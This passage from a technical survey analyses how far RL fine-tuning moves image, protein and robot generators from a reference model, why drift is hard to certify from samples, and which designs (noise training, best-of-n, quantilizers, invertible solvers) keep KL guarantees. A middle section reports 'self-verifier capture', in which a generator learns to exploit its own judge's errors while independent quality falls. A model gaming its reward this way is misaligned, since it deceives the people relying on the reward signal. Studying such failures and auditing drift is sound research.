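The ratio $p/\tilde q$ never exceeds $N$, so $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde q)\le\ln N$. With probability at least 1/4, a batch of $N$ draws from $\tilde q$ contains nothing from the added part, in which case it has the same distribution as a batch from $q$. A method that often reported more than $\ln N$ on batches from $q$ would therefore overestimate $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde q)$ too often on batches from $\tilde q$.

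The limit is 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples and 13.8 nats for a million. With 10,000 samples, an auditor may be able to show that a policy has exceeded a 5-nat cap, but not a 10-nat one, however far the policy has moved. Certifying a drift of 163 nats, the joint KL estimated earlier for one image generator, would take about $10^{71}$ samples. Adding noise to the outputs doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the noised distributions.

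### Why samples cannot certify a small KL

A safeguard needs an upper bound on drift, which is even harder to get from samples. Suppose a policy matches the reference except that 0.00003 of its probability has moved to outputs the reference can never produce. Its KL divergence from the reference is infinite, yet the probability that 10,000 samples from the policy contain none of these outputs is $0.99997^{10{,}000}$, or about 74%. At a million prompts a day, the policy would produce 30 of them on average.

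With 100,000 samples, the auditor would see at least one such output about 95% of the time, but a policy that moved a tenth as much probability would usually still go undetected. Even after finding one, the auditor cannot establish from reference samples that the reference would never have produced it.

Knowing the reference's density solves that last problem, but it doesn't make drift measurable from samples in general. Suppose a policy picks uniformly from a fixed list of $10^{10}$ texts that were sampled from the reference, each with a log-probability of about −200 under the reference. The KL divergence is then about 177 nats. But 10,000 samples from the policy contain a repeated text only 0.5% of the time, and without a repeat they look like fresh samples from the reference.

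An upper bound on KL is hard to obtain from samples in general. KL equals the policy's cross-entropy (the average of $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over its outputs) minus its entropy, so bounding KL from above requires a lower bound on entropy. McAllester and Stratos prove that a distribution-free lower bound on entropy, computed from how often outputs repeat among $N$ samples, rarely exceeds $\ln(2kN^2)$, and a larger $k$ makes exceptions rarer. For $N=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, this limit is 23.7 nats.

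Even with only two possible outputs, any estimator of KL from samples has infinite worst-case squared error at every sample size. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) considers a policy that picks each output half the time, and two references that rarely pick the first. If one reference gives that output a probability of 0.00005, the KL is 4.3 nats. If the other gives it $e^{-10{,}000}$, the KL is 4,999 nats. In 61% of cases, 10,000 samples from the first reference contain no rare output, so those samples cannot be distinguished from samples from the second.

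Sampling works much better when the auditor can name and recognise the unwanted output. If it appears in none of 10,000 sampled outputs, its probability is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence. This limit is tighter than the event bound, which allowed up to 5.6% for a one-in-a-million event even when the KL was known to be 0.08 nats. However, the test covers only the failures the auditor thought of, on the kinds of prompts the auditor sampled.

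### Assumptions that make an upper bound possible

It helps to assume a cap on the likelihood ratio. Bu and colleagues show that with $k$ possible outputs, none more than $f$ times as likely under the policy as under the reference, a simple estimator needs many more than $k$ samples from the policy and many more than $kf$ from the reference. The best estimator reduces both numbers by a factor of about $\log k$. The tilted policy with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$ has $f\approx22{,}000$. If the auditor sorts outputs into 100 categories, the simple estimator needs well over 2.2 million reference samples, and it still misses any change within a category.

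Assuming a cap on the density ratio is close to circular, because the cap is a stronger form of the guarantee the auditor set out to check. For continuous outputs, estimators also rely on smooth densities, but smoothness alone isn't enough. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (2020) restricts the density ratio as well, because its estimate becomes unstable where policy samples are common and reference samples are scarce.

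Bounding the smoothed KL is more realistic than bounding the true KL. If no two outputs are more than 50 apart and the noise has $\sigma=1$, the Wasserstein bound given earlier implies that moving 0.00003 of the probability adds at most about 0.04 nats. Probability mass that the auditor misses therefore has only a limited effect on the smoothed KL.

The auditor still has to bound the rest of the movement, which is easier with control over the random seed. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare two distributions from checks that condition on a shared sampling seed. With a one-step generator, the auditor can feed the same starting noise to both networks and measure the distance between each pair of outputs. If 10,000 pairs all match, with 95% confidence at most 0.03% of noise draws give different outputs, and the smoothed KL is at most 0.38 nats.

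After RL, nearly every pair will differ, so the auditor has to average the squared distances instead. The standard margin of error for a bounded average then adds as much as 15 nats to the bound. This margin is loose, but it doesn't grow with dimension, and computing it requires no density from either network.

### What the common measures miss

The table applies four measures to two changes from the previous section. In the first, the unwanted picture, at a distance of 50 from all others, rises to 1% of outputs. In the second, every picture shifts onto a faint pattern that the reference cannot produce. The last column gives the error to expect with 10,000 samples from each model.

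| Measure | Unwanted picture rises to 1% | Every picture shifts by 0.05 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, bandwidth of 1 or more | At most 0.014 | At most 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Wasserstein distance $W_2$ | 5 | 0.05 | Near 50 |
| Accuracy of the best classifier | 50.5% | 100% | 1 percentage point |
| KL from flow likelihoods | 0.08 nats | Infinite | About 2.6 nats |

No measure in the table reliably detects the unwanted picture, and only a classifier has a good chance of detecting the pattern.

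*AgentProv* (2026) notes that, with a suitable kernel, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero only when two distributions are equal. The error of 0.09 is the margin from the concentration result for approximate Bayesian computation. Auditors already use MMD to test whether two models are the same. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies it to text from commercial services to check whether they serve the model they advertise. This is easier than measuring how far a model has moved, because a substituted model may differ on most prompts.

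The Wasserstein distance responds to both changes, but in high dimensions its sampling error hides them. If any two ordinary photographs are about 50 apart, every photograph in one batch is about 50 from its nearest match in another. Two batches from the same model then appear nearly 50 apart, although the true distance is zero. Drawing more samples reduces this error very slowly.

A classifier test trains a network to tell the two models' outputs apart. If the network is right 75% of the time on new outputs, the total variation is at least 0.5, and by Pinsker's inequality the KL is at least 0.5 nats. If the network does no better than chance, a better classifier might still distinguish them.

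In principle a classifier also measures KL, because the best one outputs the log of the density ratio. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, describe why this fails when the models are far apart, a problem called the density chasm. A weak classifier can then separate every training sample even though its ratio is badly calibrated. For example, a classifier that relies only on a colour tint may be 100% accurate and still not distinguish a drift of 20 nats from one of 2,000. For a simpler estimator that fits the log-ratio as a weighted sum of features, *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators* (2025) proves that no solution exists if one sample's average features lie outside the region that the other sample's features span.

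*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares networks trained to remove noise from each model's outputs. With the right weighting of noise levels, the difference between their errors equals the smoothed KL summed over both directions. The test shuffles the labels of held-out samples to measure how large a difference arises by chance, which keeps the false-alarm rate at its chosen level however poor the networks are. It detected real differences up to 33 percentage points more often than the strongest alternative. Poor networks can still miss a difference, so a negative result doesn't bound the drift.

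For ODE flows, an auditor with access to the weights can compute log-likelihoods by the change of variables and average the difference between the policy's and the reference's over samples. Hutchinson's estimate of the divergence is noisy in high dimensions. By the variance formula in *Divergence-Suppressing Couplings for Rectified Flow* (2026), using one random direction for an image of 65,536 numbers gives an error on the order of 256 nats. Averaging over 10,000 images reduces it to about 2.6 nats. Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026), in *StAD*, reduce the noise by training a second network to predict the divergence, but then the likelihood depends on that network's accuracy.

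A likelihood also says little about content. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026), simple test images received higher likelihoods than complex ones.

### Typical images from a drifted generator

Chen and Pan used flow likelihoods to study models that both generate images and answer questions about them. A model's reward is the score it gives to the answer "Yes" when asked whether its own image fits the prompt. In the resulting failure, which they call self-verifier capture, this reward rises while independent measures of quality fall.

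Three quantities in the study go by the name of KL or drift:

- The training penalty is a KL divergence between the probabilities that the current and frozen networks assign to the 12 images in a group, computed with KVPO's surrogate. Its coefficient was zero in the main runs.
- $D_k$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the policy at step $k$ to the original model, estimated from flow likelihoods and used only for analysis.
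- $d_k$ is the average squared difference between the scores that the current judge and a locked copy give to the same images. It tracks changes in the judge, and a later version of the method uses it to decide when to request outside scores.

Only $D_k$ estimates how far the distribution of images has moved.

The main experiment used a 2 × 2 design on Scale-RAE, a 3.9-billion-parameter generator. The judge scored either how well an image matched its prompt (semantic) or how accurately the network could remove noise from it (denoising). The judge used either a frozen copy of the weights or the shared weights that training was changing. All four versions trained the same parts of the generator for 2,000 steps, with five random seeds each.

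Chen and Pan measured typicality by converting each image's likelihood under the original model into a distance. This distance is below 0.414 for 95% of the original model's own images. They measured diversity relative to the original model.

| Judge | Weights | Change in GenEval (points) | Typicality distance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.345 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | 0.378 | 0.85 |
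| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.267 | 0.61 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | 0.245 | 0.56 |

With the frozen semantic judge, GenEval fell 7.6 points from 49.5, although the images stayed within the original model's typical range. The policy had learned to produce ordinary-looking images that the judge scored too highly. Sharing weights between the policy and the judge did further damage because training then changed the judge too. On a fixed set of good and bad images, the shared judge's chance of ranking a good image above a bad one fell from 0.81 to 0.63.

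Human raters saw the same pattern. When they expressed a preference about which image better matched the prompt, they chose the original model over the frozen-judge version 68% of the time, but they had no clear preference on visual quality. The most common faults were wrong actions or poses. In 87% of comparisons, raters saw no distortion in either image.

These results concern single images. The denoising runs show why typicality is a poor measure of drift. They lost about 40% of their diversity, yet their images scored as more typical than those of the semantic runs. Typicality measures only the cross-entropy part of KL and ignores the loss of entropy. A generator that always returned the same ordinary photograph would pass the test, even though its KL divergence from the original model would be infinite.

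The evidence on drift of the whole distribution comes from $D_k$, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. As $D_k$ rose to 3.5, the rank correlation between the frozen semantic judge and a panel of three outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18. A $D_k$ of 3.5 is about 12 nats. At that distance, the event bound allows an output with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference to reach a probability of 94%. Proving that much drift from samples alone would take at least 200,000 samples.

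Later checkpoints had drifted further, but they had also spent longer exploiting that judge's errors, which would lower agreement at any given KL. The correlation therefore doesn't show that drift by itself made the judge unreliable. The main runs also don't test whether a KL anchor would have helped, since they had no KL penalty. Clipping had no effect either, because the runs made only one update per batch.

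A separate set of 35 runs varied the strength of the surrogate KL penalty. No run both learned enough and kept the outside scores close to their starting level. At a coefficient of 0.5, the outside score still fell by 0.48 standard deviations. At 1, it fell by only 0.07, but the model learned little. Chen and Pan conclude that limiting movement cannot separate learning from exploitation. That conclusion is too strong for KL anchors in general because, as explained earlier, this penalty doesn't bound the KL between the generators.

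The alternative was to lock the judge early in training and have the outside panel score one image in 16. The outside score then fell by only 0.03. But the penalised runs used a judge with shared weights, so part of this advantage comes from locking the judge.

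## Which anchors keep a KL guarantee without the policy's likelihood?

Samples alone cannot prove that a policy is close to its reference, so a guarantee has to come from how the policy is built. Training only the input noise of a frozen generator can give a guarantee, as can selecting among the reference's own outputs. Invertible samplers give exact likelihood ratios, but under more restrictive conditions. Methods that compare learned scores only estimate a KL, and the estimate depends on a second network.

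### Training the noise instead of the generator

A deterministic generator $g$ turns noise $z$ into an output. Suppose fine-tuning leaves $g$ alone and changes only the distribution of the noise, from the standard normal $p_0$ to some $q$. Both policies then pass their noise through the same function, so the data processing inequality gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(g_\#q\,\|\,g_\#p_0)\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0),$$

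where $g_\#q$ is the distribution of $g(z)$ when $z$ comes from $q$. The bound works even for a one-step generator whose outputs lie on a thin set, because both policies share that set.

The simplest change is to shift the mean of the noise by a vector $m$, which gives a KL of $\|m\|^2/2$. A shift of length 0.4 gives 0.08 nats, and a shift of length 2 gives 2 nats. A constant shift also limits the probability of rare outputs more tightly than the KL bound alone does. A shift of length 2 can raise an output's probability from one in a million to at most 0.3%, while the event bound for 2 nats allows 19%.

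Anchoring the noise gives the same optimal output policy as anchoring the outputs. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that tilting the noise distribution by $e^{r(g(z))/\beta}$ makes the outputs follow exactly the tilted policy that a KL anchor on outputs would aim for. At this optimum, the noise KL equals the output KL. For other noise distributions, the noise KL can be larger because it also counts changes that don't affect the output.

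### Approximating the noise KL

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, train a network $f$ that reads the starting noise and corrects it, so the frozen generator receives $z+f(z)$. If the correction is invertible, the noise KL is exactly

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tfrac12\|f(z)\|^2+\operatorname{tr}J-\log|\det(I+J)|\Big],$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. The determinant is too expensive to compute in high dimensions, so training penalises only the first term.

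If $f$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ below 1, the two missing terms sum to at most $N(-\log(1-L)-L)$ in absolute value for $N$ noise values. SDXL-Turbo, a one-step image generator, uses 16,384 noise values for a 512 by 512 pixel image. With $L=0.1$ the error could reach 88 nats, and guaranteeing an error below 1 nat requires $L$ to be about 0.01 or less. Nothing in the loss limits $L$ directly.

The simplified penalty can stay small even when the correction reduces diversity. If the correction always sets one noise value to zero, the penalty is 0.5 nats, but the true noise KL is infinite because the corrected noise lies in a set of zero volume. If it instead shrinks that value to a tenth of its size, the penalty is 0.4 nats and the true KL is 1.8 nats.

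Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, avoid the determinant by making the correction random. Their method, LeNO, has three steps:

1. Draw starting noise $z$ and let a network predict a correction $\mu(z)$.
2. Add $\eta\mu(z)$ and fresh Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$.
3. Rescale the result to the original length of $z$ and feed it to the frozen generator.

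If $\mu$ is zero, this procedure leaves the distribution of the noise exactly as it was. The random step changes only the direction of $z$, and every direction stays equally likely. The trained procedure therefore differs from the untrained one only in the mean of a Gaussian step, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)\ \le\ \frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\|\mu(z)\|^2 .$$

The correction need not be invertible, and its Lipschitz constant doesn't matter. The bound covers the deployed sampler because LeNO takes the same random step in training and in deployment. The Gaussian step also has an exact likelihood ratio, which LeNO clips as PPO does.

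A valid bound can still be large. With the image settings, $\eta=0.3$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the bound equals 1.125 times the average squared length of $\mu$. Keeping it at 5 nats would limit the typical shift $\eta\mu$ to a length of about 0.6, while the noise vector, which has 16,384 entries, has a typical length of 128. If the entries of $\mu$ had a typical size of 0.1, the bound would be 184 nats. The penalty coefficient is 0.01, so 100 nats count about as much as one standard deviation of reward within a group. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore has to measure $\|\mu\|^2$ on fresh noise and prompts after training.

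The bound can also be far above the true KL. Without the rescaling, a constant shift of length 1 would give a true KL of 0.48 nats but a bound of 12.5. A larger $\sigma$ would tighten the bound, but rewards improved most at $\sigma\approx0.2$, and the gains collapsed when $\sigma$ exceeded about 1.2.

For protein structures, LeNO also clips the predicted correction, which caps the bound however long training lasts. With the clipping limits and noise widths used, the cap is 0.625 nats per amino acid residue, or 37.5 to 80 nats for the experiments' proteins, which have 60 to 128 residues. That is too high to limit how probable a one-in-a-million event can become.

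Shin and colleagues use a more flexible noise distribution. Their Noise Policy Optimization (NPO) trains an ODE flow that turns standard normal noise into better noise for the frozen generator. NPO computes its likelihood ratio from an ELBO, which they call a "heuristic surrogate". Its anchor penalises squared differences between the trained flow's velocities and those of a flow that leaves the noise distribution unchanged.

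That penalty doesn't bound the noise KL. A flow that moves every noise value almost onto the nearest multiple of 0.01 needs only small velocities, but its KL can be arbitrarily large. The frozen generator still makes a certificate possible, because the noise flow's density can be computed with the change-of-variables formula. A developer could use that density to estimate the noise KL after training, though the estimate would require the computation and have the estimation noise described earlier.

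### What noise training achieves

Kim and colleagues trained a separate network for each of three rewards on SDXL-Turbo. They also retrained the noise hypernetwork on the same rewards, using its default settings. The hypernetwork needs the reward's gradient, while LeNO needs only reward scores.

| Method | Network evaluations per image | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
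| SDXL-Turbo | 1 | 5.339 | 21.932 | 0.761 |
| Noise hypernetwork | 2 | 5.382 | 21.951 | 0.939 |
| LeNO | 2 | 5.460 | 22.715 | 1.019 |
| Best of 800 images | 800 | 5.714 | 22.993 | 1.201 |
| LeNO, best of 50 images | 100 | 5.952 | 23.191 | 1.444 |

On SANA-Sprint, another one-step generator, GenEval rose from 0.67 to 0.70 with LeNO and 0.71 with the hypernetwork, although neither trained on it. After 800 training steps on SDXL-Turbo, LeNO's images were 99% to 105% as diverse as the original model's by two measures. With a one-step protein generator, the share of designable structures rose from 15% to 31%, and with a larger version from 29% to 42%, though the structures also became slightly more alike. A structure counts as designable if software can find an amino-acid sequence predicted to fold into nearly the same shape.

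In experiments by Shin and colleagues, training the noise also did less damage than training the generator. In four-step image generation, Flow-GRPO raised the target rewards but substantially reduced diversity and agreement with the prompt, while NPO preserved both better. In a protein task that rewarded a varied mix of structural elements, none of the structures generated after Flow-GRPO training were designable.

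Even with a frozen generator, the output distribution can move far from the original. On a task that rewarded text about a given topic, NPO raised the average score from 0.14 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the two-bin inequality, any policy that achieves this increase has a KL of at least 1.6 nats from the original. In the protein task, NPO raised the reward from −0.85 to 0.81, while choosing the best of 256 structures reached only −0.29. Best-of-256 selection has a KL of at most 4.5 nats and usually gets close to the highest reward possible at its KL, so NPO probably moved considerably further from the original than it did.

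The noise bound no longer holds once the generator's weights change. For example, if an update adds a faint pattern to every image, the noise KL is zero but the output KL can be infinite. LeNO and the noise hypernetwork predict corrections with the generator's own architecture, adding small trainable adapters to its frozen weights. The adapters must be off when the network generates the image, or the two policies no longer turn noise into images with the same function. The number of sampling steps and the decoder must also stay fixed.

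The noise flow makes generation take 2.2 to 2.6 times as much compute, so Shin and colleagues suggest distilling it into a one-step map. The generator would stay frozen, but the one-step map may give the noise no density, in which case the noise KL would be infinite or impossible to compute.

### Selecting among the reference's outputs

Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws $n$ outputs from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward. An output can be returned only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its probability in a single draw. The likelihood ratio to the reference is therefore at most $n$. This bound holds for any reward function, even when the density can't be computed.

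The KL is lower than this cap suggests. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \le\ \log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.84 nats for $n=16$ and 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$. Earlier papers often used this formula as the exact value. It is nearly exact when the same output rarely appears twice among the draws, but it can be far too high. If the reference has two equally likely outputs, the KL never exceeds $\log2\approx0.69$ nats, however large $n$ is. The proof assumes finitely many outputs with distinct rewards. Beirami and colleagues cite later work that extends the bound to continuous outputs, such as those of diffusion models.

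For rare outputs, the cap on the ratio is much more useful than the KL. Best-of-16 can raise a one-in-a-million output to at most 16 in a million. The KL of 1.84 nats alone would not rule out a probability of 16%.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) sets the cap directly. It ranks the reference's outputs by reward and samples from the top fraction $f$, keeping their relative probabilities as they were. Every output in that fraction becomes $1/f$ times as likely and all others become impossible, so the KL is $\log(1/f)$. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

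$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{cost}]\ \le\ \frac1f\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\text{cost}].$$

A quantilizer's bound applies even if nobody knows how to measure the damage. If the reference's outputs cause one dollar of hidden damage on average, a quantilizer with $f=1/16$ causes at most 16 dollars on average. This holds even when the damage is heavy-tailed, as long as its average under the reference is finite, whereas a small KL does not limit the average damage in that case.

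Best-of-$n$ satisfies the same cost bound with $n$ in place of $1/f$. When both methods cap the ratio at 16, the quantilizer's average output ranks at the 97th percentile of the reference's outputs, compared with the 94th for best-of-16, but its KL is 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. A developer who doesn't know the exact threshold for the top fraction can still apply the quantilizer by drawing 160 outputs and returning one of the best ten at random, which also keeps every ratio at or below 16.

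Best-of-16 generates 16 candidates for every output, so generation takes about 16 times as much compute. The caps on the ratio also multiply when a system selects repeatedly. If it chooses each of ten consecutive video chunks by best-of-16, the cap for the whole video is $16^{10}$, or about a trillion.

Selecting among images from a trained noise policy can also undo the protection. With a KL of 0.08 nats, the noise policy could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million picture to 1%. Selecting the best of 50 images, as in the last row of the table above, could then return that picture 39% of the time.

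### What distillation loses

To avoid repeated sampling, developers can train a new model on the selected outputs. Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2, an open language model, was fine-tuned on best-of-$n$ outputs, and several later papers study how to distil the procedure. The new model only approximates best-of-$n$ sampling, so the cap of $n$ doesn't apply to it.

Ordinary training on selected samples minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, with the new model as the second argument. This divergence can be small even if the new model sometimes produces outputs that selection would almost never return. For example, with a divergence of 0.01 nats, an output that best-of-16 returns at most 16 times in a million could still make up 1% of the new model's outputs, about 600 times that limit.

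After distillation, developers can still compute an ordinary language model's KL from the reference, but they cannot compute a one-step generator's, which is infinite if the new weights move the set of possible outputs. To keep a guarantee, a developer could distil the selection into the input noise and leave the generator frozen. Golden Noise, an earlier method, does this by learning from a stored set of favourable noise vectors. Kim and colleagues found almost no gain when they applied it to SDXL-Turbo, although Golden Noise's training data came from a different model and it was not trained on the target rewards.

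### A sampler that runs backward exactly

Freezing the generator limits what RL can teach it. *GenPO++* updates the weights of a flow policy and still computes exact likelihood ratios. An ordinary solver is hard to reverse because each step evaluates the velocity at the very state that the reverse step has to find. *GenPO++* solves this by carrying the last two states along as a pair:

$$x_{i+1}=(1-c)\,x_i+c\,x_{i-1}+(1+c)\,\Delta t\,v_\theta(x_i).$$

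The step outputs the pair $(x_{i+1},x_i)$. To undo it, one evaluates the velocity at $x_i$, which is already known, and solves for $x_{i-1}$ by subtracting and dividing by $c$. For a $d$-dimensional action, the step multiplies volumes by $|c|^{d}$ regardless of the network's weights. This factor cancels in the ratio between two policies, so the ratio for a pair is the density of the starting noise recovered with the new weights, divided by the density of the noise recovered with the old ones.

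The robot executes only the final state, $x_1$, as its action. The ratio for the pair of previous and final states, averaged over the possible previous states, equals the exact action ratio, so the unclipped objective is correct. By the data processing inequality, the KL over pairs is at least the KL over actions, so keeping the pair KL below 0.01 nats also keeps the action KL below that limit.

With a single step, the action is a function of $x_0$ plus $c$ times an independent Gaussian draw, and this noise gives the policy its likelihood. The KL between pairs is the average squared change in that function, divided by $2c^2$. Invertibility has introduced the same kind of noise as the kernel in approximate Bayesian computation, with $c$ as the bandwidth, but here the noise is part of the deployed policy, so the bound applies to the actions the robot takes.

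The KL guarantee requires deployment to use the same paired solver and to draw its starting noise at random. The robot experiments also include success rates with the starting noise set to zero. The guarantee no longer applies there, because the action in each state is a single point.

The published method is also a trust region, not an anchor, because it compares each policy with the previous one. It adjusts the learning rate based on the measured KL, with a target of 0.01 or 0.02 nats, but doesn't enforce the target as a limit. A developer could add an anchor by using the same formula to compute the ratio to a frozen reference, as long as the reference used the same solver.

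Training a simulated humanoid took 20.8 minutes, compared with 13.3 for PPO with a Gaussian policy, 72.1 for FPO and 132.3 for GenPO, an earlier invertible method that doubles the action's dimensions. FPO took longer partly because its training schedule was heavier. The gradient passes back through every solver step, so more steps use more memory and can make training unstable. A large coefficient $c$ distorts the original flow, but a small one magnifies rounding errors because each reverse step divides by $c$. Over five steps, the divisions alone magnify an error about fourfold at $c=0.75$ and 100,000-fold at $c=0.1$.

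### Estimating a KL from learned scores

Few-step image generators often learn by imitating a slower diffusion model, the teacher. One common technique, distribution matching, already contains a KL term. It adds noise to the student's outputs and compares two scores at the noisy image: the teacher's, which comes from the frozen teacher network, and the student's, which comes from an auxiliary network that trains continuously on the student's outputs. The gradient of the KL term is an average of

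$$\big(s_{\text{student}}(x_t)-s_{\text{teacher}}(x_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial\theta},$$

where $x_t$ is the student's output with a share $t$ of noise mixed in. If both scores are exact, descending this gradient reduces the smoothed KL from the student to the teacher, averaged over noise levels. Added noise keeps that quantity finite even for a one-step generator.

*Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives its whole training objective from this idea. The target is the tilted policy described earlier, with the teacher as the reference, so the method (RTDMD) trains the distribution-matching term and a reward term together.

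In *TDM-R1*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine the same kind of KL term with a learned surrogate reward. They argue that the path KL in ordinary diffusion RL is unnecessarily strict because it constrains every point of a trajectory. The path KL is never smaller than the KL between outputs. Their surrogate reward compares a diffusion model with a moving average of its own past weights, so it does not limit total drift. Only the KL term toward the pretrained teacher acts as an anchor.

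Both methods depend on the auxiliary network accurately tracking the student's output distribution. Suppose the teacher's outputs are standard normal and the student's mean has moved to 0.5, but the auxiliary network still estimates it at 0.4. The pull back toward the teacher is then 20% too weak. An auxiliary network identical to the teacher would produce no pull, whatever the student generated.

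Huang and colleagues consider this lag a practical problem because the student changes at every iteration and the auxiliary network gets only a few updates in between. They add a regulariser that makes the auxiliary network's predictions at neighbouring noise levels agree. On SD3.5, the best regularisation strength raised PickScore from 22.01 to 23.57, and weaker or stronger regularisation gave smaller gains. PickScore was one of the training rewards, so the result shows that the auxiliary network matters for training, but not that its KL estimate is accurate.

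Even exact scores would bound only a smoothed KL, measured after adding noise. This can be small even when the true KL is infinite. Suppose a faint pattern shifts every picture by 0.05. The smoothed KL is then at most 0.001 nats for an even mix of image and noise. It can reach 3 nats at 2% noise, but only one in fifty evenly spread noise levels is below 2%.

The image results are still good. In *TDM-R1*, training a four-step version of SD3.5 on GenEval raised its score from 0.61 to 0.92 without lowering any of five quality measures outside the reward. RTDMD raised a four-step FLUX.2 model's GenEval score from 0.77 to 0.90 and its HPSv3 score, which it did not train on, from 12.9 to 15.6. These scores make a large loss of typical quality unlikely, but they don't measure the KL or how often rare outputs occur.

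### Comparing the guarantees

The noise and selection bounds hold for each prompt separately if the developer measures any average in them for that prompt. Averaging over prompts weakens these bounds the same way it weakens an ordinary KL limit.

| Method | What it bounds | Conditions | Does the bound cover the deployed sampler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise correction (LeNO) | KL from the frozen generator | Generator frozen, same random step in use, size of corrections measured or clipped | Yes |
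| Noise hypernetwork | The same KL, approximately | Generator frozen, correction invertible, missing terms computed or shown to be small | Yes, once the missing terms are included |
| Noise flow (NPO) | Nothing through its training penalty | Generator frozen, noise KL computed separately | Only with that separate calculation |
| Best-of-$n$ | Ratio at most $n$, KL at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$ | Independent draws from the unchanged reference, selection for every output | Yes, but not a model distilled from it |
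| Quantilizer | Ratio at most $1/f$, KL at most $\log(1/f)$ | The same | Yes, but not a model distilled from it |
| Paired solver (*GenPO++*) | KL between successive policies, through the KL of pairs | Same solver and random starting noise, KL measured after each update | Yes, but not with zero starting noise |
| Learned score differences (RTDMD, TDM-R1) | No certified quantity; estimates the gradient of a smoothed KL to the teacher | Accurate auxiliary network at every noise level | Only as an estimate |
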